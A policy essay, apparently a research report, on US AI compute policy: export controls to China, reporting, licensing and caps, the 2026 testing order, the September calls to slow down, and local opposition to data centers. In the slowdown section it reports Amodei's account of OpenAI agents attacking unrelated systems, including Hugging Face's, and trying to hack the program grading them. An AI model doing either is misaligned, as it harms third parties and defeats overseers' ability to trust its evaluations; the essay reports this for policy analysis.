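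Chips that left America wouldn't necessarily help China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents the contest over AI infrastructure as one for democracies in general, and by that standard a cluster that moved to Japan would still be on the democratic side. Congress could also limit companies' total compute, including what they hold overseas, instead of limiting individual data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Such a limit wouldn't bind foreign companies that bought the chips instead.

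China would gain mainly if its developers could rent or smuggle those chips. Until recently, much of the renting was legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still working out how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that loophole. The rule also requires licenses for five countries where the risk of diversion is high, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes serious trouble for Chinese developers, partly because American AI companies are also cracking down on distillation.

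Export controls could affect the US lead over China more than a fairly severe limit on domestic compute. Rhodium Group forecasts that the US lead in compute in 2027 would be 12 to one under strict enforcement and seven to one under a more permissive policy. If Washington enforced the controls strictly and also cut American compute by 40 percent, the lead would still be about seven to one. This comparison assumes that none of the lost 40 percent reaches China, which the controls would have to ensure.

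The Trump administration has been inconsistent about keeping compute from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described AI as a critical strategic contest with China and predicted that the United States would have 80 percent of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). Yet the Commerce Department approved licenses to sell China more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records are marked "Approved, not shipped".

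If each of those chips performed like an H100, they would add more than 40 percent to the two million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that a larger sale of three million Nvidia H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

People who favor such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology and slow its efforts to make its own. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the United States can't afford to lose any of its advantage in compute. A reporting rule would send no chips to China, so anyone who opposes it because of the race should object much more strongly to selling China 879,000 chips.

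So far Beijing has done more than Washington to hold up deliveries of H200s. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that about 600,000 of them were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. China apparently wants its companies to buy domestic chips, even though that leaves them with less compute for now.

### The argument against each kind of rule

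The race argument is strongest against a cap that the United States adopts alone. If a cap froze American compute, a seven-to-one lead over China would last 2.8 years if China's compute doubled every year, or 4.8 years if it grew by 50 percent a year. China could hardly keep up either rate without foreign chips, so good export controls would make the lead last longer. But the United States would lose more ground to China every year the cap stayed fixed, and Congress might be slow to raise it.

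A narrower cap would give up less of the US lead. Parrack proposes limiting the compute that AI companies use for research and development while letting them run existing models without limit. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. On these estimates, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, since each extra experiment helps less than the last. At that rate, a company limited to twice its rival's research compute would still do research about 1.4 times as fast, and would have over 40 percent of its compute left for safety, security and paying customers.

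Parrack's estimate compares one company with another, but he also considers the possibility that China might pool its compute. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute, divided equally among five developers, and China puts its single unit into one project. Each American developer would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project, so there would be much less room for a cap. The American companies could pool their compute too, but they are competitors and might need an antitrust exemption.

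Licensing doesn't necessarily reduce compute. Its effect on the US lead depends on how long officials take, how often they refuse, and at what stage a company needs permission. Suppose a review takes a month. If the company needs a license only to release a model, it can start training the next one during the review. Every release comes a month later, but the delays don't add up, so a lead of six to nine months shrinks by only one month in total. If the company needs a license before each training run and can't prepare during the review, four runs in a row would add four months of delay.

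Officials could avoid most of that loss by reviewing plans early and setting firm deadlines. They could also handle licensing much worse. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline after an abrupt license order from the Commerce Department. If officials routinely refused licenses, the requirement would amount to a cap. The race argument is a good reason to design licensing carefully, but it is a reason to reject licensing only if the government can't run it competently.

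Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something between licensing and a cap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he pairs the limits with strict export controls. Anthropic would benefit if those controls weakened its Chinese competitors, but they also complement the limits, because a slower American pace is less risky if China can't buy the chips to catch up.

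Requiring companies to report doesn't take chips or electricity away from anyone. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of the time needed came to about 333 hours a year for each company. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would be roughly $67,000, about the cost of two of the million H100-equivalents of capacity at Abilene. Even if reporting took ten times as long as estimated, it would not affect the race with China.

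Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives another reason to doubt that modest rules would affect the race. It argues that the quality of large general-purpose models depends mainly on compute, where the United States is far ahead, and that China is most likely to win in applications, such as putting AI into factories. A reporting rule for the largest training runs wouldn't apply to a company that makes robots or runs a warehouse.

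The one real security objection to reporting is that a government file listing the largest clusters, their owners and how they protect their models would be valuable to Chinese spies. Officials would have to guard it well and avoid collecting details they didn't need. But satellites can already find most very large data centers, so a leak of locations alone would reveal little.

### If AI speeds up its own development

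The strongest argument for protecting even a small lead comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. If AI doubled the speed of research every six months, a developer six months ahead would always be working twice as fast as its rival, and the gap between them would keep growing. A rule that delayed US developers by six months could then cause the United States to lose its advantage permanently.

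According to Rhodium Group, the main unresolved question in the debate over chip controls is whether fully automated AI research would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. Fully automated research isn't yet possible but may be close. Experiments still take time, and a rival that can steal or copy a model doesn't have to repeat the work. If those obstacles to a decisive lead are large, a short delay would matter much less.

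The same possibility strengthens the case for going slower. If models could improve faster than their developers can check them, the leading developer would also be the first to risk losing control. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A more cautious company might have lost less time. He also argues that the leading companies are not on course to secure their models against foreign governments. If so, China could close much of the gap by stealing those models, no matter how fast American developers moved.

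Automated research would also make total compute more valuable, because chips could do the work of researchers. That helps the country with seven or nine times as many chips, provided its limits leave it enough to use. This is a strong argument against freezing all American compute for years, but a weaker one against limiting the most dangerous kind of research for a few months. It gives almost no reason to oppose reporting, since officials would need reports to know that a company had begun to automate its research.

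### What an agreement with China would require

If both countries accepted the same limit, neither would have to fall behind. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Trump has rejected a slowdown, though his administration agreed with China in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

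Chinese officials have recently written about AI risk in stronger terms. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). According to the essay, advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

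These statements make it harder to claim that China's leaders ignore the danger, but they do not prove that China would slow down, accept a limit on compute or let foreigners inspect its data centers. China can set safety standards and still build data centers rapidly, and it could write its AI law mainly to control what models tell its citizens. An essay in a party journal may also be meant to make China look responsible abroad. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s isn't evidence of restraint either, because Beijing has an obvious commercial motive to protect Huawei.

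A verifiable agreement would therefore need evidence from inside both countries. Each government would have to know how many chips the other had, where they were and whether anyone was using them for a forbidden training run. Satellite images can help estimate the number of chips, but they can't show smuggled chips in an ordinary warehouse, chips that a Chinese company rents abroad, or what a cluster is computing.

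Requiring US companies to report would supply much of the missing information on the American side. If the two governments agreed to limit any single training run to 10^27 operations, for example, the US government would first need a list of the clusters that could exceed the limit, then records of how their owners used them. China would need a similar system, and the United States would have little standing to demand one if it did not require its own companies to report.

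## Whether promoting compute closes off reporting, licensing and caps

The federal government has had no reporting rule since January 2025, although one would help Washington negotiate with China and would barely slow American companies. It has never licensed or capped domestic compute. One possible reason is that officials who describe compute as a national asset find it hard to restrict.

The campaign for more compute reduced the room for reporting, licensing or a cap if Washington would have been more likely to adopt one of them without the campaign, given the same president, Congress and known dangers of AI. Showing that the campaign grew while the rules disappeared isn't enough, because a change of president could explain both.

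Promoting compute may also close off some kinds of rules more than others. A cap contradicts a policy of building as much as possible, but a company can file a report and keep building. Promotion could even make some rules easier to introduce, since a developer that wants federal land or a grid connection has a reason to accept conditions.

### Five ways it could work

Promotion could narrow the room for rules in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence behind.

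| What promotion might do | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem as a shortage | Officials drop oversight from their plans once they start talking about scarcity | The same officials ask for more compute and for reports on it |
| Make limits look like concessions to a rival | A rule becomes weaker after opponents cite China | People who worry most about China also support rules |
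| Give agencies a duty to promote | An agency with both jobs neglects oversight | The agency is strict with companies it is helping |
| Create investors, workers and towns that depend on construction | These groups fight rules on training and models | They fight only limits on building |
| Justify preemption | Federal officials cite AI leadership to override state rules on compute | They leave state rules on compute alone |

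Officials who think the country has too little compute would see a cap as making the shortage worse. But they would also have a reason to want reports, because they can't manage a shortage without knowing how much compute exists. The Commerce Department gave a similar reason for its 2024 draft rule. The government already collects such information about oil and electricity, which OpenAI compares with compute. The Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics office, requires oil companies to report their stocks every week and power-plant owners to report their capacity, so comparing compute to oil is a poor argument against requiring reports on it.

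The comparison with a rival is more flexible, since politicians can use it without estimating how much a rule would shorten the American lead. They can also use it against people who propose limits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that by early June 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee suspected China of fueling opposition to American data centers and had asked the White House to look into it.

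A duty to promote compute could affect the two departments most likely to oversee it. Commerce, which would have collected the reports, now has orders to finance data centers. The Energy Department leases land for them, and under a 2025 order called the Genesis Mission it must adopt AI in its own scientific work. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright and other officials met representatives of 24 technology companies in December 2025 to coordinate on the order. An official in either department probably has more to gain from a new data center than from complete reports.

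Still, Commerce's June 2026 license order for Anthropic's newest models was very strict. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that the White House feared people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The White House used export-control law because the US has no law specifically on AI safety. Officials were willing to restrict AI even while promoting it, though they gave up within weeks.

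The groups that depend on construction are growing quickly. In June 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent, was raising $85 billion to build data centers, according to Transformer. The capacity OpenAI has leased in Pike County, Ohio, would cost around $240 billion to build and equip, at Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt. Investors in AI companies have also paid for growth that a cap might prevent. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion.

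How hard investors would fight a rule should depend on what it would cost them. A cap that left a gigawatt of chips idle would cost their owner hundreds of millions of dollars a month, whereas a reporting rule would cost almost nothing. Workers have so far focused on rules that affect construction. Transformer credits unions with helping to defeat bills to regulate data centers in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania, but construction workers have no obvious reason to oppose safety tests on a finished model.

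The government could become one of these investors. Transformer also reports that ten Trump administration officials may hold up to $43.8 million in SpaceX or xAI stock, and that senior officials have discussed taking federal stakes in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsored the moratorium bill, wants a public fund that would take 50 percent of the largest companies' stock as a tax. The fund would spread AI profits more widely, but would also give every later Congress a financial reason not to cap compute.

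Federal preemption could remove existing state rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting order. If federal law overrode both acts without replacing them, compute would no longer trigger such duties anywhere in the country.

### What the timing shows

An administration can promote compute and also ask companies to report on it, as Biden's did. OpenAI published its first paper on compute as a national asset in September 2024, the same month that Commerce published its draft reporting rule. When Biden offered federal land for data centers on 14 January 2025, his reporting order was still in force, and the offer added further disclosure duties.

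Trump revoked Biden's reporting order the day before he hosted the Stargate announcement on 21 January, but he had decided to revoke it long before. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, describing it as a burden on innovation and a vehicle for left-wing ideas. OpenAI's first paper came two months later, so its campaign can't explain the promise.

Licensing had also failed before the campaign began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licensing by an independent body. Congress enacted no licensing requirement, even though OpenAI had asked for one.

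Altman did change his position. In May 2025 he testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race and strengthening American computing. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired it, asked how a European-style system of prior approval would affect the race, and Altman called the idea "disastrous". By then OpenAI was asking Washington for faster permits and more power. That fits the claim, although a company with more products to release would have disliked prior approval anyway.

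The timing therefore shows that promoting compute didn't end the federal reporting rule, but not whether it has kept the rule from coming back.

### Party, ideology and dislike of regulation

Party politics could explain much of the record. A Republican president had an obvious reason to cancel a Democrat's order, and House Democrats later had reasons to oppose a Republican's bill. But Hawley's work with Blumenthal doesn't follow party lines, and Republicans disagree about how much to regulate AI.

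Ideology is a separate explanation for opposition to AI regulation. Some of Trump's advisers believe that faster AI progress is good in itself and that its dangers are exaggerated. The most influential has been David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's AI czar. Someone with that view would oppose mandatory testing even if the country had plenty of electricity.

A general dislike of regulation explains the events of 2025 particularly well. Trump canceled Biden's AI reporting order along with dozens of unrelated orders, and when he replaced the land order that July, he dropped its labor and energy conditions as well as its conditions on models. If treating compute as a national asset had been the decisive reason, one would expect him to have been tougher on the compute conditions than on the rest, but he removed them all.

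### The Senate licensing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, reviving Biden's threshold. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing program and provide information about their models on request. They couldn't deploy a model without complying, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations. This is close to licensing, although Congress would decide on a permanent system later.

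The bill has not become law. Neither chamber has held a floor vote on it, so there is no roll call of opponents and little record of their reasons. Its failure is weak evidence for any one explanation because it is consistent with all of them. Its sponsorship is more informative, because Hawley has taken a hard line on China for years and evidently doesn't think that competing with China rules out testing American models before release.

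### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It opens with the argument that leadership in AI will bring American "dominance across many domains". Trump also described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry", which exaggerates the burden of a light reporting rule.

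Trump created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money, including broadband grants, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law does not concern compute. Some Republicans objected to overriding the states, including Byron Donalds, the front-runner for the party's nomination for governor of Florida.

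The order begins with American dominance, but its one provision on compute counts against the claim. Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. The exemption doesn't extend to the lawsuits or the grant conditions, and it probably wouldn't protect the California and New York laws, which regulate developers and use compute only to decide which models they cover. The dominance argument therefore threatens reporting duties more than it threatens a town's power to refuse a data center.

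### The testing order of June 2026

The best evidence that fear of losing the lead in AI can weaken a rule comes from May 2026. Trump called off the signing of an order on testing advanced models hours before the ceremony on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which gave the government 30 days rather than 90 to review a model before release, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

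Participation is voluntary. Trump also expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Ten days later, Commerce used its export powers to impose its license requirement on Anthropic.

The order has no compute threshold. Officials decide which models it covers through classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. These tests measure ability directly, while compute is only a rough proxy for it, but officials can't test a model before it exists. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew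 of it. Under the 2024 draft rule, Anthropic would probably have had to disclose its training plans months earlier.

Transformer credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with rescuing the order. Bessent is one of the administration's keenest promoters of compute, yet he wanted the government to test models, which counts against the claim that promoting compute closes off regulation. Dean Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan in the White House, thought the order was a mistake because it was "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". If he is right, an administration committed to promoting compute has made it easier for a successor to introduce licensing.

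The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as part of Trump's deregulation, listing it alongside the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Promotion seems to have affected how much officials could require and how they described it, but it didn't stop them from acting. Officials also kept the testing framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it so that outsiders could see how the review worked.

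### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

Two days after Trump signed the testing order, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer called it the best and most serious AI safety bill yet. The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing office, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year. Frontier developers would have to publish safety information, much as California and New York laws require, and hire auditors licensed by the center. The auditors would judge whether a company was following its own plan and whether it was doing enough to prevent catastrophes.

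The draft would license auditors rather than models, and it contains no cap. If it copies the state laws' definition of a frontier model, who has to report would again depend on compute. As released, it would not require companies to follow an auditor's advice, but a Trahan aide told Transformer that the version they planned to introduce would.

In exchange, the federal government would override state laws on developing AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate their deployment. This part caused most of the opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, two groups that favor regulation, opposed the bill. Transformer notes that preemption might have blocked some child-safety laws without an adequate federal replacement, and would have stopped states from strengthening their rules on frontier models. Some senior Republicans thought it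 too narrow, and House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms.

Safety groups feared losing state protections, and the two parties were thinking about preemption and the election. None of these objections depends on compute being a national asset, so if the bill fails because of them, promoting compute will have had little to do with it.

OpenAI has argued longer than any other company for treating compute as a national asset, but it also accepts some oversight. According to Transformer, OpenAI used a new policy blueprint that week to ask for mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models, but said the government should have no power to "approve or block deployments". That position amounts to rejecting licensing.

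### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

The largest test came in September, when some of the industry's leaders asked for help in slowing down. In July, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies had already published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They said competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

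Clark, in *Import AI 467*, counts about 1,337 signers, including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, gives 1,134, probably an earlier count. The signers asked for the means to slow down but left open whether anyone should use them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun that summer to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions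 of dollars in damage.

He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
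- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance unchecked. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver, because competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with due attention to the difficulty of checking compliance.

He was not asking companies to stop training models, and he argued that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. None of the three steps required a halt to data centers.

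Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. He also told Fortune that he would delay taking OpenAI public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also supported the call. Garekar reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it as well.

Trump refused the next day, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Johnson wanted the companies to take the lead on safety.

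Sacks told Altman and Amodei to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suggested that they were really worried about lawsuits, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could make them liable. Garekar reports that Sacks also suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors.

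On 14 September Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that the danger was "a hoax". He also asked online when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

Some critics of the industry also distrusted Amodei, though they drew the opposite conclusion from Sacks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

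What followed was largely self-regulation. On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other executives. Earlier that day he had promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia then signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by a board.

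The accord sets no penalties. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Trump also used the occasion to defend data centers, saying communities should oppose them only if they want to end up "backwards and poor".

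### Whether the framing outlasted its authors

OpenAI had spent two years telling Washington that national power depended on leading in AI. When Altman backed a slowdown, Trump and Johnson used that argument against him. Politicians who adopt a company's argument can keep using it when the company wants something else.

But OpenAI was only one of those promoting compute. Biden and Trump had both made American leadership in AI a national goal in January 2025. Other members of the coalition hadn't changed their minds either. Rugaber and colleagues report that Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down the danger of runaway AI. Trump could side with them against Altman and Amodei without defying the whole industry.

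Altman had not given up on compute either. OpenAI was still developing its sites that fall, and a company that releases models more slowly can use the same chips to serve customers or run safety experiments.

More importantly, Trump and Johnson talked about the race for AI, not about chips or electricity. Their argument depends only on the first premise of the case for compute, that the leader in AI will be more powerful. And if Trump believes the danger is a hoax, he would presumably have refused even if China had no AI industry. The episode is strong evidence that politicians use fear of China to argue against limits on AI, but much weaker evidence that promoting compute made them do it.

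### Plans for the new Congress

Congress responded to the call no faster than Trump did. Three days after Amodei's essay appeared, no vote on AI regulation was in sight, but the House was preparing to vote on protecting residents from data-center costs, according to St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. The effect on constituents' electric bills was easier for members to see than AI training runs were.

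Democrats won the House in November, and many members of the new Congress want stronger AI rules. The moratorium bill would restrict compute more directly than the other plans House Democrats promoted that month. Frank Pallone, the likely chair of the committee responsible for the bill, wants to try milder measures first. Amodei's November proposal would regulate how companies develop AI rather than restrict compute.

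Trump could veto any bill that imposed reporting, licensing or caps. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favor lighter rules, which he supports. He objects that what he calls heavy-handed regulation would sacrifice innovation. The Cato Institute, where he works, makes similar arguments about industries that are not considered strategic, so a general dislike of regulation is enough to explain his view.

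### The Atomic Energy Commission

For about 20 years, the United States had a single agency both promote and regulate a strategic technology, nuclear power. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and licensed the plants for safety. A utility needed a permit to build a reactor and a license to run it.

The Atomic Energy Commission did not regulate strictly enough. By the early 1970s critics thought it was too close to the industry, and hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of its own experts doubted its safety standards. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, while a separate agency took over research and development. The split made regulation independent, and it came about partly because supporters of more energy production,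 after the 1973 oil crisis, wanted an agency that could concentrate on it.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because the federal government controlled nuclear technology from the start and owned all the reactor fuel until 1964, so companies never expected to build without permission. AI companies started building without a license, and requiring one now would take away a freedom they already have. The nuclear case therefore shows how promotion can weaken an existing regulator, but it can't be used to predict whether Congress will create one for AI.

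The government's promotion of compute does affect where Congress should put a regulator. The Energy Department, which in 1977 absorbed the agency that had taken over nuclear research, leases land to data-center developers. Hawley and Blumenthal would also have it test AI models. The Obernolte and Trahan draft relies on an office in the Commerce Department, which has orders to finance data centers. An independent commission would avoid both conflicts, but the White House wants Congress not to create new regulatory bodies for AI, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

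## Whether opposition to data centers reopens the way to compute limits

While the federal government promoted compute, much of the public turned against data centers. By the fall of 2026, most Americans opposed a data center near their home, New York had paused new permits, and voters in dozens of towns were about to restrict construction. This opposition could give supporters of AI regulation the popular backing that their proposals have lacked. So far it has mostly produced measures on electricity bills, land and water. The main bill that would limit how companies use compute came from people worried about AI itself.

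### What the polls measure

In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 percent of US adults opposed building an AI data center in their area (48 percent strongly), and 27 percent favored it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that only 53 percent opposed having a nuclear power plant nearby. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) predicted local activism and lawsuits, and said that politicians who favored a local project were probably taking a risk.

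The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that opposition to new local data centers rose from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March to 61 percent in one that ran from 16 June to 19 July (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*, 2026). The question was similar in both surveys. The second survey covered 1,320 adult citizens, which gives a margin of error of about three points for a simple random sample. If the first was about as large, chance could explain a change of roughly four points, but not 12.

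Gallup and Annenberg found very different levels of opposition in March. Gallup asked about an "AI data center", and almost everyone took a side. Differences in question wording and answer options probably explain much of the gap, so the rise within Annenberg's surveys is more informative than either organization's exact figure.

In both Annenberg surveys, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Opposition to data centers grew by 12 points between the surveys without any increase in demand for AI rules. Respondents who wanted more regulation could have been thinking of deepfakes, children's chatbots or job losses as easily as large training runs.

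The totals also set a range for how many people could belong to an alliance between the two causes. If 61 percent oppose local data centers and 68 percent want more regulation of AI, between 29 and 61 percent must hold both views. Even 29 percent is a large group, though few of its members may care enough about both issues to vote on them.

### Pauses and cost bills in the states

New York began a one-year pause on permits in July 2026. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it.

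Legislatures elsewhere have concentrated on costs. In March, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few states had enacted regulations for data centers and that many left the matter to their utility commissions. Several legislatures were already working on bills:

- **Oklahoma** lawmakers sent their governor a bill in May, after a unanimous vote, that tells electric suppliers and regulators how to manage demand from data centers, cryptocurrency mines and AI facilities (Oklahoma House of Representatives' *OK Legislature Advances Data Center Ratepayer Protection Bill to Governor* (2026)).
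- **Georgia's** House voted 159 to 5 for a bill to limit the costs that utilities pass on to residents. The state Senate was considering its own bill, which would keep the cost of generating and transmitting power for data centers out of residential rates (Capitol Beat's *Bill limiting data center costs from being passed on to residents* (2026)).
- **North Carolina's** House passed a bill under which data centers would sign contracts to cover the added cost of the power and equipment they need (Carolina Leader's *North Carolina House Takes Important Step in Reducing Energy Costs for Families*).
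- **Florida's** House voted 92 to 16 to make large customers pay their full cost of service, but it removed state Senate provisions on disclosure and secrecy agreements (Particle.news' *Florida House Backs Amended Data-Center Bill With Ratepayer Protections*).

These bills are popular with legislators partly because they impose little on anyone except data centers. They may also help households less than voters expect. In Georgia, Representative Stacey Evans objected that the state's utility commission could still raise rates in response to rising demand from data centers, and her colleague Ruwa Romman said the House bill "simply codifies the status quo".

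Their objection points to a real limit of cost rules. A data center can pay for its own wires and electricity and still make power more expensive for everyone else. Suppose customers in a region use 100,000 megawatt-hours in an hour, at a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. New data centers add 5,000 megawatt-hours of demand, and the price rises to $55 because the region must run more expensive plants. The data centers pay $275,000 for their power that hour. The other customers pay an extra $500,000, which goes to power plant owners. Rules about who pays for a substation would not return that money to customers.

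### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported that by the next afternoon voters had approved 38 restrictions in California, Illinois, Maine, Ohio, New York and other states. CBS may have counted before some results were final, or may have used a different list.

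These votes are better evidence of public opinion on data centers than any candidate's victory, because the ballot question was about data centers. But the towns were not a random sample of the country, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people. A town that wanted a data center for its tax revenue had less reason to hold a vote. The results also don't show whether people objected to noise, water use, higher bills or AI.

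Democrats also won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after taking hard-line positions on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Jassem (2026) calculated in *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* that the states where Democrats flipped governorships account for 37 percent of the country's planned data-center capacity. Developers may never build much of that capacity, regardless of who governs.

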